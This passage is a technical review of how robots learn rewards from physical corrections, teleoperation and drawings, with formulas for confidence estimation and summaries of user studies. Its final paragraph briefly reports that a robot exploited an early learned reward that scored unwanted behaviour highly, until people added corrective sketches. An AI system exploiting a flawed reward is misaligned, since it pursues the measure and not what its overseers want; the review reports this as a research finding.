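To turn this into an estimate of β, they assume that a person first settles on the feature totals they want, Φ_D, and then picks a push that produces them. The reward for a push is θ · Φ_D − λ‖u‖², where λ sets how much people dislike effort. Every push that produces the same totals has the same first term, so that term cancels from the noisy-rational formula:

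P(u | Φ_D, β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) / ∫ exp(−βλ‖ū‖²) dū

The integral runs over all pushes ū that would have produced Φ_D. The weights no longer appear, so the robot can estimate β without considering any candidate θ. This makes the method fast enough to use during a push.

The integral is still hard to compute, so Bobu and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian centred on u*, the smallest push that gives the same feature totals. An off-the-shelf optimiser finds u*. If k is the number of dimensions in a push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints, the log-likelihood becomes:

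log P = −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant

Setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives k/(2β) = λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²), and so:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The bracketed term is the effort the person wasted. It can't be negative, because u* is the smallest push that would have had the same effect. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, the first version of this work, uses the same estimator without λ.

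If a push has a downward and a sideways component, and only the downward one changes the distance from the table, then u* is the downward component and the wasted effort is the square of the sideways one. With k = 2, λ = 0.1 and ‖u‖² = 25, suppose first that the least effort, ‖u*‖², is 24. The person pushed almost straight down, and β̂ = 2 / (0.2 × 1) = 10. If the least effort is instead 4, they pushed mostly sideways, and β̂ = 2 / (0.2 × 21) ≈ 0.48.

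Because the formula measures the amount of wasted effort rather than the direction of the push, it treats a hard push as harder to explain than a gentle one, even though the direction is the same. If the person in the first case pushes twice as hard at the same angle, the waste goes from 1 to 4 and β̂ drops from 10 to 2.5. A push with no wasted effort makes β̂ infinite, though a suitable prior on β would keep it finite.

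Bobu and colleagues compute a separate β̂ for each feature because people tend to change several features by accident. Computing them separately probably also avoids a problem that could arise if the alternative push had to match every feature total at once. For a robot with as many features as joints, the only push that matched them all might be the one the person had applied, and every correction would then look perfectly efficient.

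### From β̂ to a smaller step

To interpret a β̂ of 0.48, the robot needs reference values. Bobu and colleagues therefore introduce a variable E, which is 1 if some setting of the robot's weights can explain the push and 0 if none can. (The 2018 version calls it r, for relevance.) They collected pushes whose purpose they knew, computed β̂ for each, and fitted one curve to the explained pushes and another to the unexplained ones. When a new push arrives, the robot compares the heights of the two curves at that push's β̂ to get the probability that the push is explained, P(E = 1 | β̂). The choice of λ doesn't affect this probability as long as λ stays fixed, because it rescales the β̂ of old and new pushes equally.

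The robot also has to say what feature changes it expects in each case. If E = 1, they should follow the noisy-rational model. If E = 0, Bobu and colleagues treat them as random scatter around the current plan, which carries no information about θ. Writing L₁ and L₀ for the likelihood of the observed feature totals in the two cases, the most probable new weights satisfy:

θ̂′ = θ̂ + αwΔΦ, with w = P(E = 1 | β̂)L₁ / (P(E = 1 | β̂)L₁ + P(E = 0 | β̂)L₀)

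This update is the 2017 rule with its step multiplied by w, which lies between 0 and 1. If the robot is certain that the push is explained, w is 1 and the update is the same as the 2017 rule. L₁ depends on the new weights θ̂′, so they appear on both sides of the equation and the robot has to solve it numerically.

To continue the example, suppose the calibration curves give a probability of 0.9 that the nearly straight push is explained and 0.1 that the sideways one is. Suppose also that L₁ and L₀ are equal, so w equals this probability. The full step is 0.20, as before.

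| Least effort ‖u*‖² | Wasted effort | β̂ | Assumed P(E = 1 given β̂) | Step instead of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 21 | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The likelihoods will seldom be equal in practice. If the feature changes were three times as likely under E = 1, the sideways push would produce a step of 0.05 instead of 0.02. The step also depends on the width of the assumed scatter. Bobu and colleagues show that L₀ goes to zero if the scatter is extremely wide or narrow, and the robot then treats every push as reliable again. They had no automatic way to set the width and used the calibration data to help choose it.

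Small updates also add up. Ten sideways pushes that each move the weight by 0.02 move it by 0.20 in total, as far as one push that the robot trusts fully. This is a realistic worry, because a person whose robot lacks the feature they care about will see no improvement and may well keep pushing. One long push can also count as several, because the robot ignores new torque readings only while it is replanning. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier online methods for treating each correction as independent, and instead learns from the connections between corrections. The update above also ignores when a person chose to step in and anything they said while pushing.

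### Does β̂ separate the two kinds of push?

The calibration pushes came from 12 people, none of whom had taken part in the demonstration study. Bobu and colleagues asked each person to correct one thing about a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup: its distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. Participants pushed once per run, and the robot recorded the push without learning from it. The researchers then computed what β̂ would have been for robots whose models included different sets of features, so the same push could be explained by one robot's features but not by another's.

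β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes gave values near zero. Explained ones had a higher average but a wide spread, presumably because some people are better than others at pushing an arm where they want it. A difference in averages doesn't give an error rate for single pushes, and the wide spread suggests that the robot will sometimes discount a clumsy push about a feature it does know. The unexplained pushes also changed the known features by a noticeable amount, so a robot that trusted them would have learned something false.

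### What happened when the robot learned

Another 12 people corrected a robot that was learning as it moved. The study had a two-by-two design in which the robot either treated every push as reliable or scaled its learning steps using β̂, and either had or lacked the feature that participants were trying to correct. In two of the four tasks, the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants saw the desired motion beforehand, so they all taught the same thing. In the tasks where the robot lacked the feature, they were also told to correct any other unwanted changes.

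| Measure | Robot lacked the feature | Robot had the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Distance the weights travelled | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Regret here is the difference between the feature totals of the desired and actual motions. The distance the weights travelled measures how much the estimate changed along the way. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a person tries to straighten the cup, but the robot's model includes only distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot misreads one push after another and its path swings up and down, whereas the path stays smooth when β is estimated.

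Regret was lower because the robot avoided harmful changes to its behaviour. It still couldn't learn to hold the cup upright without a feature for the cup's angle, but it didn't make its height above the table worse.

Bobu and colleagues wanted to show that estimating β does no harm when the robot has the right feature. Their results are encouraging, but finding no difference among 12 people doesn't establish this. A learner with a variable β must learn a little more slowly whenever it discounts a good push, though the study suggests that this loss was small in these tasks.

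Participants also filled in a survey with three scales. They reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046). For example, they agreed less often that they had to undo their own corrections. The degrees of freedom reported with this result would give a p-value of about 0.02, still below the usual threshold. Participants' ratings of how well the robot completed the task (p = 0.348) and how well it understood how they wanted it done (p = 0.46) did not differ significantly. This seems reasonable, since neither robot could learn the missing feature.

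All this evidence comes from one laboratory, one robot arm and tasks with very few features. The study compared its method with a robot that fully trusted every push, but not with the one-feature rule, which is much simpler and also reduces unintended learning.

### Training the update rule to tolerate noise

In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) compared the two along with their own method, which changes the update rule beforehand so that a wider range of pushes will lead the robot to the right weights. Their method doesn't try to judge whether a push deserves trust.

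Their starting point is that a push helps if it leaves the estimate closer to the person's true weights, θ*, than it was before. Let g be the direction in which the ordinary rule would move the weights, and let e = θ* − θ̂ be the current error. The estimate gets closer whenever:

α²‖g‖² − 2α(e · g) < 0

With a single weight and an error of 1, this holds for any step between 0 and 2. A negative step goes the wrong way, and a step larger than 2 overshoots by more than the original error.

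Mehta and colleagues add a correction ĝ to the ordinary rule and train a small neural network to supply it. They train it on simulated people, whose true weights come from a prior the designer provides and whose pushes contain random noise. The network learns to make the left side of the inequality as negative as possible across all these pushes. Its output can't be larger than g itself, so for a single weight it can cancel or double the ordinary step but can't reverse it.

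In effect, the robot learns to interpret ambiguous pushes as signs of preferences that the designer considers likely. In one example, people either want the robot to avoid a laptop or don't care about it. Under the ordinary rule, the robot can learn opposite preferences from two nearly identical pushes. After training, it interprets all pushes in one region as "avoid" and all pushes in the opposite region as "ignore".

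They tested this with 12 people, who taught a seven-jointed arm to carry a cup around a plate and a pitcher. Each person taught three tasks to three learners: StROL, the one-feature rule, and the method of Bobu and colleagues. Participants spent less time correcting StROL, and it ended with lower regret than either of the others (p < 0.05). Participants also found StROL more intuitive to teach. With the other two learners, some corrected the arm for a long time and still got poor results, and some gave up after a few pushes.

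This doesn't show that estimating confidence is a mistake. The robot had every feature that the three tasks required, so the study tested noisy pushes rather than the missing features that Bobu and colleagues designed their method to handle. Mehta and colleagues note that a learner which discards poorly explained pushes may learn nothing from a very noisy person. StROL also had an advantage because its prior included the right answer for two of the three tasks. The statistical tests pool all three, so they don't show how well StROL did on the task that the prior left out.

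The simulations suggest that StROL's advantage depends on its prior. With 100 simulated people correcting a robot arm, StROL had the lowest regret both when the noise matched its training and when the noise was greater. When the people's preferences came from a different prior, it did no better than existing methods. In a driving simulation, it also lost its clear advantage when the other driver was noisier and more biased than in its training.

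The designer has to decide how strongly the network may override the ordinary rule. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a future robot could set this itself, by estimating how close to optimal the person is and relying more on the network when the person seems to be a poor teacher. That would be risky if the estimate worked like β̂, which also falls when the robot lacks the feature that would explain a push. The robot would then rely more on its prior and be more likely to infer a preference the person never had.

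## Using input from remote teleoperation

A person has to stand next to a robot arm to push or guide it. With teleoperation, they steer the arm through a control device, which also works from another room and suits people who can't move the arm by hand. The learner still receives a trajectory, but it now depends on the device as well as on what the person wants.

### What the device changes

Most of the arms in this research have six or seven joints, but a simple joystick has only two axes. *Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) notes that people who control an arm with a joystick often have to switch modes even in basic everyday tasks, because each mode moves only part of the arm. A gamepad has more buttons and sticks but causes a similar problem. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) found that gamepad users had to split a movement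 into separate commands for shifting and turning the robot's hand, so their trajectories were segmented.

A 3D mouse is a small cap that the user pushes and twists to set the velocity of the robot's hand. With a virtual-reality controller, the robot copies the movement of the user's own hand. Both devices control movement along all three axes and rotation around them. In *Static Is Not Enough*, Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026) had 25 people try to flip an object in a pan with each device. They succeeded in 31.2 percent of attempts with the controller and in none with the 3D mouse. Zhou and colleagues think the mouse smooths out the sudden turn of the wrist that a flip requires. Everyone used the mouse second, so they may have been tired, but they had also had more practice at the task. A robot that learned a reward function only from the mouse attempts might wrongly infer that people didn't want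 the object flipped.

*DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems that track a person's hand or phone respond late and misjudge its position. A phone moving through the air also offers no resistance, so the person can't feel how hard the robot is pressing.

Some laboratories avoid part of this with a leader arm, a copy of the robot that the operator moves by hand while the robot follows. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes this control as intuitive and precise when the two arms have matching joints. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) write in *How to Train Your Robots?* that the operator can also feel the joint limits through the copy. The drawback is the cost of a second arm.

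Li and colleagues model a device as a function that modifies the person's intended behaviour before the robot records it. Joystick-style controllers, for example, make straight lines easy, so an unusually straight or awkward path may reflect the joystick rather than what the person intended.

### A joystick that can't control tilt

The noisy-rational formula for demonstrations still applies, but its sum should include only the trajectories that this person can produce with this device. A simplified version of Jonnavittula and Losey's coffee example shows how much a wrong guess about this set of trajectories matters.

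The joystick moves the robot's hand but can't control its tilt. The cup could in principle arrive upright, half tilted or upside down, but the joystick can produce only the last two, so a person who wants the cup upright shows it half tilted.

The robot starts with even odds on two hypotheses. If the person cares about tilt, the three outcomes have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. If they don't care, all three have the same reward. With β = 3, the result depends on which options the robot believes the person had:

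| Options the robot considers | Probability of "cares about tilt" after one demonstration | After three |
|---|---|---|
| Upright, half tilted, upside down | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Half tilted, upside down | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Half tilted only | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first row, where the robot wrongly includes the upright cup, further demonstrations make it more certain of the wrong answer.

Estimating β along with the reward, as in the method for whole demonstrations, helps only a little here. If the robot initially considers β = 0 and β = 3 equally likely, then after one demonstration it assigns a probability of 0.43, instead of 0.34, to the person caring about tilt. No other value of β would raise this probability above one half. As long as the robot believes the cup could have been held upright, it never considers a half-tilted cup more likely from someone who cares about tilt than from someone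 who doesn't.

### Which mistake is safer

Jonnavittula and Losey accept that robots will get the choice set wrong and ask which kind of error is less harmful. Their proofs assume that people always pick the best available option, so adding options to the robot's estimate of the choice set can only rule out hypotheses.

If the robot counts trajectories that the person can't produce among their options, one of them may score higher than the demonstration under the person's true reward. The robot then rules out the true reward, and in the worst case becomes certain of a wrong one. If it leaves out some of the person's options, it never rules out the true reward, because the best trajectory in a set is also the best in any subset that contains it. In the worst case, the robot considers only the demonstration, so every hypothesis fits and it learns nothing.

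This guarantee doesn't fully hold for people who make mistakes. With a finite β, even a small choice set can mislead the robot. For example, if every alternative the robot considers happens to be longer than the demonstration, the robot will treat the demonstration as evidence that the person likes short paths.

The robot could wait for people to reveal what they are able to do, but people demonstrate what they want, so they seldom show their worse options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone with β = 5 has just two options, tilting the cup or flipping it over, the robot has at most a 29 percent chance of seeing the flip in 50 demonstrations. They therefore generate alternatives from each demonstration in three ways:

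- **Noisy deformations** bend the trajectory at random, as if the person had made small slips.
- **Sparse inputs** produce a similar trajectory with less joystick input.
- **Consistent inputs** produce a similar trajectory with fewer changes of command.

For the last two, the robot searches for a sequence of joystick commands U that minimises

‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ · penalty(U)

Here g(U) is the trajectory that the commands would produce. The penalty is large when the commands contain a lot of input (the sparse case) or change often (the consistent case). Each trajectory comes from a sequence of commands, so the device can produce it. The random deformations alter the trajectory directly, so the device may not be able to produce the result.

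The idea is that someone who put in less effort would have spilled more coffee, so by comparison a half-tilted cup looks like an attempt to keep it upright.

Jonnavittula and Losey tested this with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to teach a seven-jointed arm three tasks. The experimenters made each task impossible or very hard to demonstrate properly. In one, participants had to get the arm around an obstacle but could not rotate its hand. In another, they had to stack a marker while random noise disturbed the robot's motion. In the third, moving the cup across the table also tilted it. The robot that used all three kinds of alternatives estimated the reward weights more accurately and had lower regret than a robot that assumed people could show any trajectory. It also did better than one that used only noisy deformations, and participants rated it higher than both (p < 0.01).

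The method learns a reward, but the designer still sets β in advance. The method may also mistake a deliberate action for one forced by the operator's limits. In the table above, a skilled operator who tilted the cup on purpose would look the same as one who couldn't avoid tilting it, and a robot using the second row would infer that both wanted the cup upright. The study didn't test this, because all of its participants faced real limits.

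### Giving control back to the person

Often the person steering the robot wants help with the current task and isn't trying to teach the robot anything. In shared autonomy, the robot guesses the operator's intent and blends its own motion with theirs. It usually chooses from a fixed list of intents, such as reaching for a particular object. If the operator wants something not on the list, the robot pulls them towards the wrong goal.

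Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, use β to detect this. Each known intent has its own cost function, and the robot estimates a separate β for each:

β̂ = tk / (2(C_past + C_rest − C_best))

In this formula, t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in the robot's action. C_past is the cost of the motion so far, C_rest is the lowest possible cost of finishing from the current position, and C_best is the lowest possible cost of the whole task from the start. The bracket therefore measures the excess cost of the person's motion if this was their intent, much like the wasted effort in the estimate for physical corrections. The factor t allows for the excess that builds up over a longer motion. Zurek and colleagues also add a constant to the bracket to keep β̂ finite when there is no excess.

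The robot picks the most likely intent and gives the person a share of control equal to 1/β̂, or full control if β̂ is below 1. Suppose k = 2 and ten steps have passed. If the wasted cost is 2, β̂ is 5 and the person keeps 20 percent of control. If the wasted cost is 40, β̂ is 0.25 and the person keeps full control.

A robot that relied on the probability of each intent would only compare the intents with each other, just as a learner with a fixed β only compares reward weights. Zurek and colleagues simulated a motion towards a goal that was missing from the robot's list. The probability of one wrong goal quickly approached 1, so a robot relying on probability would have taken full control. Relying on β̂ would have left the person in charge, because it stayed low for every goal.

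When β̂ is below a threshold for every known intent, the robot asks for demonstrations of the new task. It learns a reward from them, in the form of a cost function, and adds it to its list of known intents. The learning step uses a standard method with a fixed β, so confidence determines when the robot learns a new task but doesn't affect how heavily it weights each demonstration.

Eleven people tried the system during the COVID-19 pandemic, using a keyboard to steer a simulated seven-jointed arm. The researchers compared the system with no assistance and with a conventional method that fixes β at 1 and takes more control as the arm nears the predicted goal.

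| Task | Result with estimated β |
|---|---|
| Reach a known goal | About as good as the conventional method, with less effort and error than no assistance |
| Reach an unknown goal or pour from a cup, before learning | Less effort (p = 0.0005) and error (p = 0.005) than the conventional method, and about the same as no assistance |
| Reach the same unknown goal, after five demonstrations | Less effort than no assistance, but no improvement in error or efficiency |
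| Pour from a cup, after five demonstrations | Better than no assistance |

In the pouring task, the conventional method produced an efficient motion, apparently because it forced people to the wrong goal and stopped them from pouring.

Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator pursuing a known goal could look like one with a new goal. The keyboard probably adds to this problem. The robot compares the operator's motion with the best path the arm could follow, but the operator has only eight keys, each of which moves or turns the robot's hand in a fixed direction. Some of the inefficiency the formula measures may therefore come from the keyboard, which is one reason to measure β separately for each interface.

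### Doubt about what a command means

A robot may also be unsure which motion a joystick command stands for. Some assistive arms use a neural network to predict the velocities of all seven joints from the arm's current state and a two-axis joystick input. Zhao and colleagues estimate how far to trust these predictions.

Their network predicts a range for each joint velocity as well as a best guess. The robot then adjusts the ranges for a new user, using examples in which it knows the motion the user intended. This technique is called adaptive conformal prediction. It keeps a running value m, and a lower m means wider ranges:

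m′ = m + 0.005 × (0.1 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the intended motion fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. A miss lowers m by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits balance one miss. The ranges therefore miss about 10 percent of the time in the long run, whatever the user does.

With these settings, the long-run guarantee ensures only that the miss rate is within about 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps, and it ensures nothing after 100 steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real use is finite and rely on their experiments to show that the method is useful.

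In a cup-grasping task, one of the researchers played the new user, and a fixed rule generated the joystick inputs. The original ranges contained the intended motion 52.7 percent of the time, and the adjusted ranges contained it 92.6 percent of the time. Three other people watched a robot's motion and chose the joystick inputs that seemed natural to them. For these people, the original ranges contained the intended motion less than 10 percent of the time. The adjustment raised this figure, but not to the 90 percent target.

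This method measures doubt about the person's next movement rather than about the reward, which describes what they want from the task as a whole. With a leader arm, for example, the robot can determine almost exactly which motion the operator intends, but it may have no information about why they avoid the laptop. The two kinds of doubt can overlap, because the ranges also widen when people in the training data had different preferences, such as picking up a mug by the lip or by the handle. Zhao and colleagues say their method can't distinguish these differences from imprecise control.

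The method doesn't learn a reward. Errors in the mapping would still affect a reward learner that used the same joystick, because the learner could treat a motion caused by such an error as one the person chose.

*REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) uses a policy that chooses the robot's actions directly, without a reward function. The robot uses its uncertainty about what to do next to decide whether to ask for remote control, a smaller correction or a choice between options. Hagenow and Shah assume that the operator knows the right action, and they use β only for the error that the interface adds. A low β in their model therefore could not mean that the robot has misunderstood what the person wants.

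### Remote control compared with hand guidance

Guiding the arm by hand has mostly done better in recent comparisons, though the result depends on the task. Vanc and colleagues had eight people teach three tasks with each of three methods, then replayed the recordings on the robot. The table gives the share of successful replays and the average length of a demonstration.

| Method | Picking up a peg | Measuring with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
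|---|---|---|---|
| Hand guidance | 88.0%, 17 s | 83.0%, 20 s | 58.1%, 24 s |
| Gamepad | 99.2%, 26 s | 80.3%, 39 s | 53.1%, 65 s |
| Hand gestures | 92.7%, 38 s | 72.2%, 42 s | 48.8%, 75 s |

Hand guidance was always the fastest, but the gamepad was the most reliable for picking up a peg, which needed little rotation. Smith and Kennedy (2024), in *Towards Accessible Robot Control*, found a similar pattern with 25 people and six other tasks. In their study, hand guidance had the highest success rates, and people using a 3D mouse had particular trouble with large rotations and tight spaces.

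Kim and colleagues compared hand guidance with phone and webcam tracking in a study of ten people. All three methods controlled the robot's fingers in the same way and differed only in how they controlled the arm. When participants pulled a block from a Jenga tower, 94 percent of attempts succeeded with hand guidance, 69 percent with the phone and 44 percent with the webcam. Successful attempts took about 10 seconds with hand guidance, 50 with the phone and 36 with the webcam.

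Li and colleagues also trained robot policies on the recordings. One person gave 100 demonstrations of each task by hand guidance, by virtual-reality controller and by 3D mouse. Hand guidance led to the best policies for opening a drawer and flipping a glass, but it did worse for pressing a sanitiser pump. Hand guidance records the arm's positions but not the commands that would produce them, so the robot has to replay the motion to recover the commands. For the pump, copying the positions didn't reproduce the force of the press. In a separate study, 12 people needed less practice with hand guidance (p = 0.038), yet most said they would use teleoperation to collect a large dataset.

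None of these comparisons involves inferring a reward. Li and colleagues and Kim and colleagues train policies, while the others only measure how well people perform the task or how well the robot can replay it. A demonstration that scores well on these measures could still mislead a reward learner. *Towards an intuitive industrial teaching interface for collaborative robots* (Dall’Alba and Boriero, 2025) reports a study of 20 people in which using a gamepad took longer than hand guidance but produced shorter paths and lower contact forces. Dall’Alba and Boriero count this as higher quality, which is reasonable for programming an assembly robot. But a reward learner with a feature for path length could infer that the gamepad users cared more about short paths, when the only difference was the device.

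## Using drawings as input

Someone who draws the path they want on a photograph doesn't have to move a robot, so they aren't limited by its joints or by a joystick that can't tilt the cup. Drawing a line is also quick. But a line contains much less information than a demonstration, and a reward learner has to account for what is missing.

### What a line leaves out

Suppose a camera hangs 1.5 metres above the table and points straight down at the laptop. The person draws the cup's path as a line across the laptop. Paths 10 cm and 50 cm above the laptop would both produce this line. If the robot's model puts a 30 cm-radius sphere around the laptop, the low path goes 20 cm into it and the high path stays outside. The line therefore fits both a person who doesn't care about the laptop and one who is being careful with it.

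The same happens away from the centre of the image. A point at distance x to the side of the camera's axis and depth z lands f·x/z pixels from the centre, where f is the focal length. With f = 1,000 pixels, a point 28 cm to the side at a depth of 140 cm lands 200 pixels from the centre, as does a point 20 cm to the side at a depth of 100 cm. Every pixel corresponds to a ray of positions. A depth camera doesn't help, because it measures the distance to the table and the laptop, while the person still draws in two dimensions.

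A bare line also omits the tilt of the cup, the speed of the motion and the force of any contact. A learner has to guess the timing to compute the efficiency feature from the line. The photograph shows only the starting scene, so the learner also can't tell whether the cup moved with the closed gripper.

Even the type of mark can be unclear. *SketchDynamics* (2026), a paper on drawings for animation, notes that static sketches often don't distinguish annotations from parts of the scene. A loop around the laptop could be a path, an area to wipe or an area to avoid. The household robot system in *AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) accepts both paths and areas, and people can add a few words to clarify a drawing.

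### From drawings to a policy

The most complete attempt to fill these gaps comes from Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues (2025), in *L2D2*. Their system works in six steps:

1. A fixed camera photographs the arm and the table. On a touchscreen, the person draws a line from the gripper, uses three sliders to set its rotation at chosen points, and marks where it should open or close.
2. The person names the objects that matter. A vision-language model finds them in the photograph, and the system pastes them into random new positions and fills in the gaps. The person makes a new drawing on each synthetic image, so nobody has to rearrange the table.
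3. A neural network converts each pixel on the line into a position in space. It learns this from random arm positions whose pixels the system can calculate.
4. A simple rule simulates the objects. If the gripper closes near an object, the object moves with it from then on.
5. The system trains a policy to copy the reconstructed motions.
6. The person gives a few physical demonstrations or corrections. The system uses them to adjust the conversion from pixels to positions, reconstructs all the drawings again, and retrains the policy on the drawings and then on the physical data.

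In the last step, Mehta and colleagues found that simply merging the two datasets didn't work well because the many drawings outweighed the few physical examples.

The third step can't recover the height of the cup above the laptop. Because the network minimises squared error, the one position it outputs for each pixel is roughly the average of all the training positions on the ray. If the arm can move between 0 and 60 cm above the table, the output above the laptop is about 25 cm, whether the person wanted 10 cm or 50 cm. The physical demonstrations can shift this output towards heights that suit the task, but two people who draw the same line still get the same path.

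Mehta and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing where to put the camera. They measure the information loss as the share of the arm's variation in position that lies along the camera's line of sight:

loss = Var(z) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + Var(z))

The best camera looks along the direction in which the arm's positions vary least. Principal component analysis finds this direction. For example, if the arm moves evenly through a box 100 cm long, 80 cm wide and 60 cm high, a camera looking down loses 18 percent of the variance, while one looking along the length loses 50 percent.

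This rule is sensible for copying motions in general but could be poor for learning a reward, because it weights distance equally in every direction. In the box, it favours the overhead camera, which doesn't capture the cup's height above the laptop, the one thing a person worried about spills would want to show. A reward learner would do better to choose the view that best separates the features in its hypothesis space.

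L2D2 does not learn a reward function or model confidence in the drawings. Training treats every reconstructed step as correct, however carelessly the person drew it. The system gives the physical data priority over the drawings, but the designers fixed that priority in advance, regardless of what the drawings contain.

### How well L2D2 worked

Researchers commonly ask people for the missing depth in two ways. *RT-Trajectory* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, 2023) adds height information to a line on a single image, and *Sketch-to-Skill* (Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) has people draw the same motion on two images from different angles. Mehta and colleagues compared L2D2 with simplified versions of both, and with joystick teleoperation, on a six-joint arm.

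Expert users first taught the robot to lift a cube and to push a bowl to the middle of the table. Each method received 60 demonstrations per task, which for L2D2 meant 50 drawings and 10 physical demonstrations. Over ten test positions, L2D2 did significantly better than the two-image method on both tasks and better than the height method on lifting. Its results did not differ significantly from those obtained with 60 joystick demonstrations (p = 0.67 for pushing, p = 0.37 for lifting). Training on drawings alone gave significantly worse results than the full method on both tasks.

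Twelve people who had never used the drawing interfaces then taught the robot to put a block in a bin and to scoop from a bowl. They practised each method for five minutes and gave five demonstrations per task. With L2D2, four of these were drawings and one was physical. The researchers pooled everyone's data before training. L2D2 beat both other drawing methods (p < 0.05) and again did not differ significantly from the joystick (p = 0.69 for scooping, p = 0.14 for the block task).

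L2D2's main advantage was speed. Participants could make about 20 drawings in the time that 10 physical demonstrations took. Some of the time saved probably came from the synthetic images, since people had to rearrange the objects by hand for every other method. Eight of the 12 participants preferred drawing to the joystick, and 11 preferred L2D2 to the other drawing methods. Some were unsure how to specify heights, and drawings of the same motion on two images often didn't match.

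These results suggest that drawings can replace most of the physical demonstrations in simple tasks, though ten test runs per policy can't establish that two methods are equally good. The physical demonstrations were also given by joystick, which is often slower than guiding the arm by hand. In a longer task with a bowl and a can, Mehta and colleagues report no significant difference between L2D2 and the joystick (p = 0.441), but their test statistic, t(18) = 11.37, would mean a very large difference, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

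### Motions, goals and distributions

Other methods differ in what a drawing represents and in how much uncertainty they keep. Zhi, Zhang and Johnson-Roberson (2023) call their approach Diagrammatic Teaching in *Instructing Robots by Sketching*. In *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024), people draw the result they want instead of the motion.

| Method | What the drawing stands for | Where depth comes from | Distribution over trajectories |
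|---|---|---|---|
| L2D2, Mehta and colleagues | The motion | A learned conversion and a few physical demonstrations | No |
| Diagrammatic Teaching, Zhi and colleagues | The motion | Drawings on two views | Yes |
| RT-Trajectory, Gu and colleagues | The motion | Height added to the line, in one version | No |
| RT-Sketch, Sundaresan and colleagues | The final arrangement of the objects | The trained policy | No |

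In Diagrammatic Teaching, the person draws the motion a few times on each of two camera views. For each moment in the motion, the system estimates which pixels the lines are likely to pass through. It sends rays from those pixels into the scene, keeps the points where rays from both cameras nearly meet, and fits a distribution of smooth trajectories to them. Zhi and colleagues tested this in three simulated scenes by comparing the result with drawings on a third view that the system had not seen. The average path was off by 3 to 5 percent of the image width. A straight line between the correct endpoints was off by 7 to 10 percent in the two scenes with a box and a shelf.

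A reward learner could use such a distribution, but its width reflects how much the person's lines differ, not β. The width also includes a little noise that the researchers add to keep the estimate from collapsing onto a few lines. The lines may differ because the person's hand is unsteady or because they don't mind which way the cup goes, and the method can't separate these causes without a reward. Barron, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Instructions for Robot Motion Generation*, use similar ray casting but set the width in advance. In their system, a vision-language model uses the person's sketch only as an example for drawing new lines in each new scene.

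Gu and colleagues trained a policy on about 73,000 recorded demonstrations, each paired with an image of the arm's path. A person can then draw a path for a new task, and the policy follows it as well as it can. Across seven unfamiliar skills, it succeeded in 50 percent of trials with a 2D line and 67 percent when the line's colour also encoded height. This is fairly direct evidence that the depth missing from a 2D drawing matters. They also point out that people can't mark where the robot must follow the line strictly, such as near a fragile object. A single confidence value for the whole drawing wouldn't let people do this either.

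RT-Sketch gives some idea of how much a drawing's quality matters. When the robot had to move one object near another, it missed the intended positions by 7.2 pixels on average with freehand sketches and by 3.5 with sketches traced over a photograph, though there were only five trials of each. The policy has no explicit measure of how rough a sketch is, so it can't become more cautious with a poor one. Sundaresan and colleagues trained the policy to imitate demonstrations partly because they saw no easy way to define a reward for matching a sketch.

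Yu and colleagues do let drawn paths influence a reward. Their robot already receives a reward for the task, r, and they add a bonus for moving like the sketches:

r′ = r + λ log D

D is the output of a network trained to distinguish steps in the sketched paths from the robot's own. A step with D = 0.9 lowers the robot's reward by 0.1λ, while one with D = 0.1 lowers it by 2.3λ. The designer sets a single λ for all sketches, which amounts to a fixed confidence in them. The bonus also rewards resemblance to the path, with no inference about why the person drew it there.

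### Drawing the reward itself

A drawing can also represent the reward directly. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced reward sketching, in which a person watches a video of a robot and draws a curve of its progress over time, from 0 to 1. For example, the curve rises when the robot picks up a block and falls if the robot drops it. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. A neural network learns to predict the curve from the camera images and then scores all the other recordings.

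Cabi and colleagues found that people largely agreed on which moments in a video were better but used the scale differently, so they train the network mainly on order. If the sketch puts one frame more than 0.2 above another, the network has to score it at least 0.1 higher, or it receives a penalty equal to the shortfall. For example, if a person draws two frames at 0.3 and 0.6 and the network scores them 0.50 and 0.55, the penalty is 0.05. This penalty ignores sketched differences of 0.2 or less, which gives some protection against unsteady drawing. A second penalty trains the network to recognise which frames count as success.

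This tolerance is the same for everyone. The network doesn't estimate how reliable each person is, so a curve drawn by someone who misunderstood the task counts as much as any other.

The method trained a real robot to lift a block in 80 percent of ordinary test cases, with 894 sketched recordings, and to stack blocks in 60 percent, with 1,201. Early versions of the learned reward gave high scores to some unwanted behaviour, and the robot exploited this. People then sketched curves for the recordings where this happened, and two or three rounds usually fixed the problem.

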